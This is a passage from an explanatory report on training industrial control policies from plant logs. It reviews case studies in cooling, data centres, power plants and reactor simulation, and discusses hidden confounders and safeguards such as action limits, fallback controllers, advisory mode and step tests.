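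*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem at two commercial sites. The researchers trained their model on the log of a fixed program that rarely varied its settings. The model predicted well, but its predictions often did not change when the researchers changed the settings. They used engineering knowledge to build a few dozen tests. Each test altered one setting in a recorded situation and compared the predicted effect with the expected one. The researchers then decided whether to deploy a model mainly by its combined score on these tests, rather than by its prediction error.

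The researchers improved the models in two ways. They kept only 50 of 176 measurements, leaving out known confounders even when this increased prediction error. To learn the effect of the condenser pumps, they also discarded the old program's log, which was about ten times larger than the data from their own controller's exploration. In three-month trials that alternated daily between the new and old controllers, the new one used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The trials could not show how much each change contributed. Luo and colleagues considered some influences that sensors don't measure, such as dirt building up in heat exchangers, and retrained the model every day, but they did not specifically correct for hidden confounding.

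A policy trained on logs can still work well. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained on 15 to 20 months of logs from automatic controllers in two server rooms, with a penalty for departing from the logged actions. Over 2,000 hours of live operation, cooling energy per unit of server energy fell by 14% to 21% with no temperature violations. The 21% figure comes from comparing one day in November with a few hours in May, so it is less reliable than the reductions of 14% to 18% measured on neighbouring days. The model includes server load and incoming water temperature as outside influences, but the method does not correct for unrecorded ones.

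Only one of these live studies involved policies learned from human operators. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) trained policies on one to two years of records from coal-fired power plants in China, covering more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls. Four plants adopted the system, which displays recommended settings for operators to carry out. In six tests at two of the plants, the largest gain in combustion efficiency within about an hour ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points.

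The test design is weak because each figure is the highest value reached after a test began, and there was no comparison period to establish what the operators would have achieved alone. The researchers acknowledge that extreme heat and pressure prevent sensors from capturing everything in the boiler. Operators can type in the coal's chemical properties, which supplies one missing input, but the training does not allow for the possibility that operators had responded to other missing inputs.

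Cloned controllers can break safety constraints even when no inputs are hidden from them. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) cloned an optimising controller for a simulated nuclear reactor and gave the clones every input. Across 1,000 simulated runs of 48 hours, the clone that most closely matched the optimiser's actions broke a safety constraint in 4.7% of runs, while a slightly less accurate one did so in 2.2%. When the same clones only supplied the optimiser's starting guess, nearly all of them met the constraint in every run, and the optimiser needed about 15% less computing time.

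There is therefore very little published evidence on operators' unrecorded knowledge, and none of these studies compares a policy trained with a record of a sound, smell or phone call against one trained without it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) finds only a few hardware applications of controllers that imitate a computationally demanding optimiser. *Facilitating Reinforcement Learning for Process Control Using Transfer Learning* (2024) recommends cloning abundant historical plant data to give a controller a safer starting point, but in the plant above that starting point would be x = −2y. *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* (2026) warns more clearly that its learned action effects are not strictly causal, because unobserved disturbances and feedback may influence them.

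### Limits, fallbacks, advice and step tests

**Action limits.** Lazic and colleagues restricted both the range of each control and how far it could move in one step. Such limits reduce the damage a bad policy can do but do not correct the policy. If d has varied between 5 and 15, the operator's settings have ranged from −6 to −2. Restricting the clone to that range when d is 10 would keep the output between −2 and 6, but the clone would swing from one extreme to the other indefinitely.

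Limits based on similar past situations can be worse. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) keeps each action within a "safety corridor" around a weighted average of what operators did in the most similar recorded states. If the data historian held only x and y, the corridor would be centred on the unstable rule x = −2y.

Smoothing works better in this example. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues averaged each new setting with the previous four. With the same averaging, the clone's deviation would follow

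e_t+1 = −0.8(e_t + e_t−1 + e_t−2 + e_t−3 + e_t−4)

and would slowly die away. The price is a slower response when d really changes, and in another plant the added delay could cause instability.

**Fallback controllers.** At the sites that Luo and colleagues studied, the old program took back control if the new controller exceeded a constraint by too much or found no permitted action. Staff could also switch the new controller off at any time, and someone had to turn it on again by hand. Getting the constraints right took a lot of joint work because the facility managers had never needed to express them so rigorously. A fallback protects against a hidden disturbance only if it can cope with that disturbance. For example, if the fallback is an operator who relies on the sound of the pump, someone must remain close enough to hear it.

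In **advisory mode**, the policy recommends settings and an operator decides whether to use them. As with clinicians, operators' reasons for rejecting advice can reveal missing inputs. But advisory mode would not expose the unstable clone if the operator kept choosing the settings. With d steady at 10, the output would stay at 2 and the clone would recommend −4, the same setting the operator was using. As in shadow operation, the fault would appear only once the clone's own settings determined the next output.

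Official guidance recommends several of these protections. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries, warns that process models can drift over time and that safety processes can be bypassed. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the guidance also stresses human involvement in decisions, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection.

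In a **step test**, an engineer changes one control by a small, fixed amount, holds it there and watches the response. In the plant above, raising x from −4 to −3.5 while d stays at 10 would raise the output from 2 to 3. The model fitted to the log predicts a fall of 0.25, so one step is enough to show that the model has the sign of the effect wrong. Because d may drift during a test, the engineer should repeat the steps in both directions at random times and ask the operator to note anything unusual.
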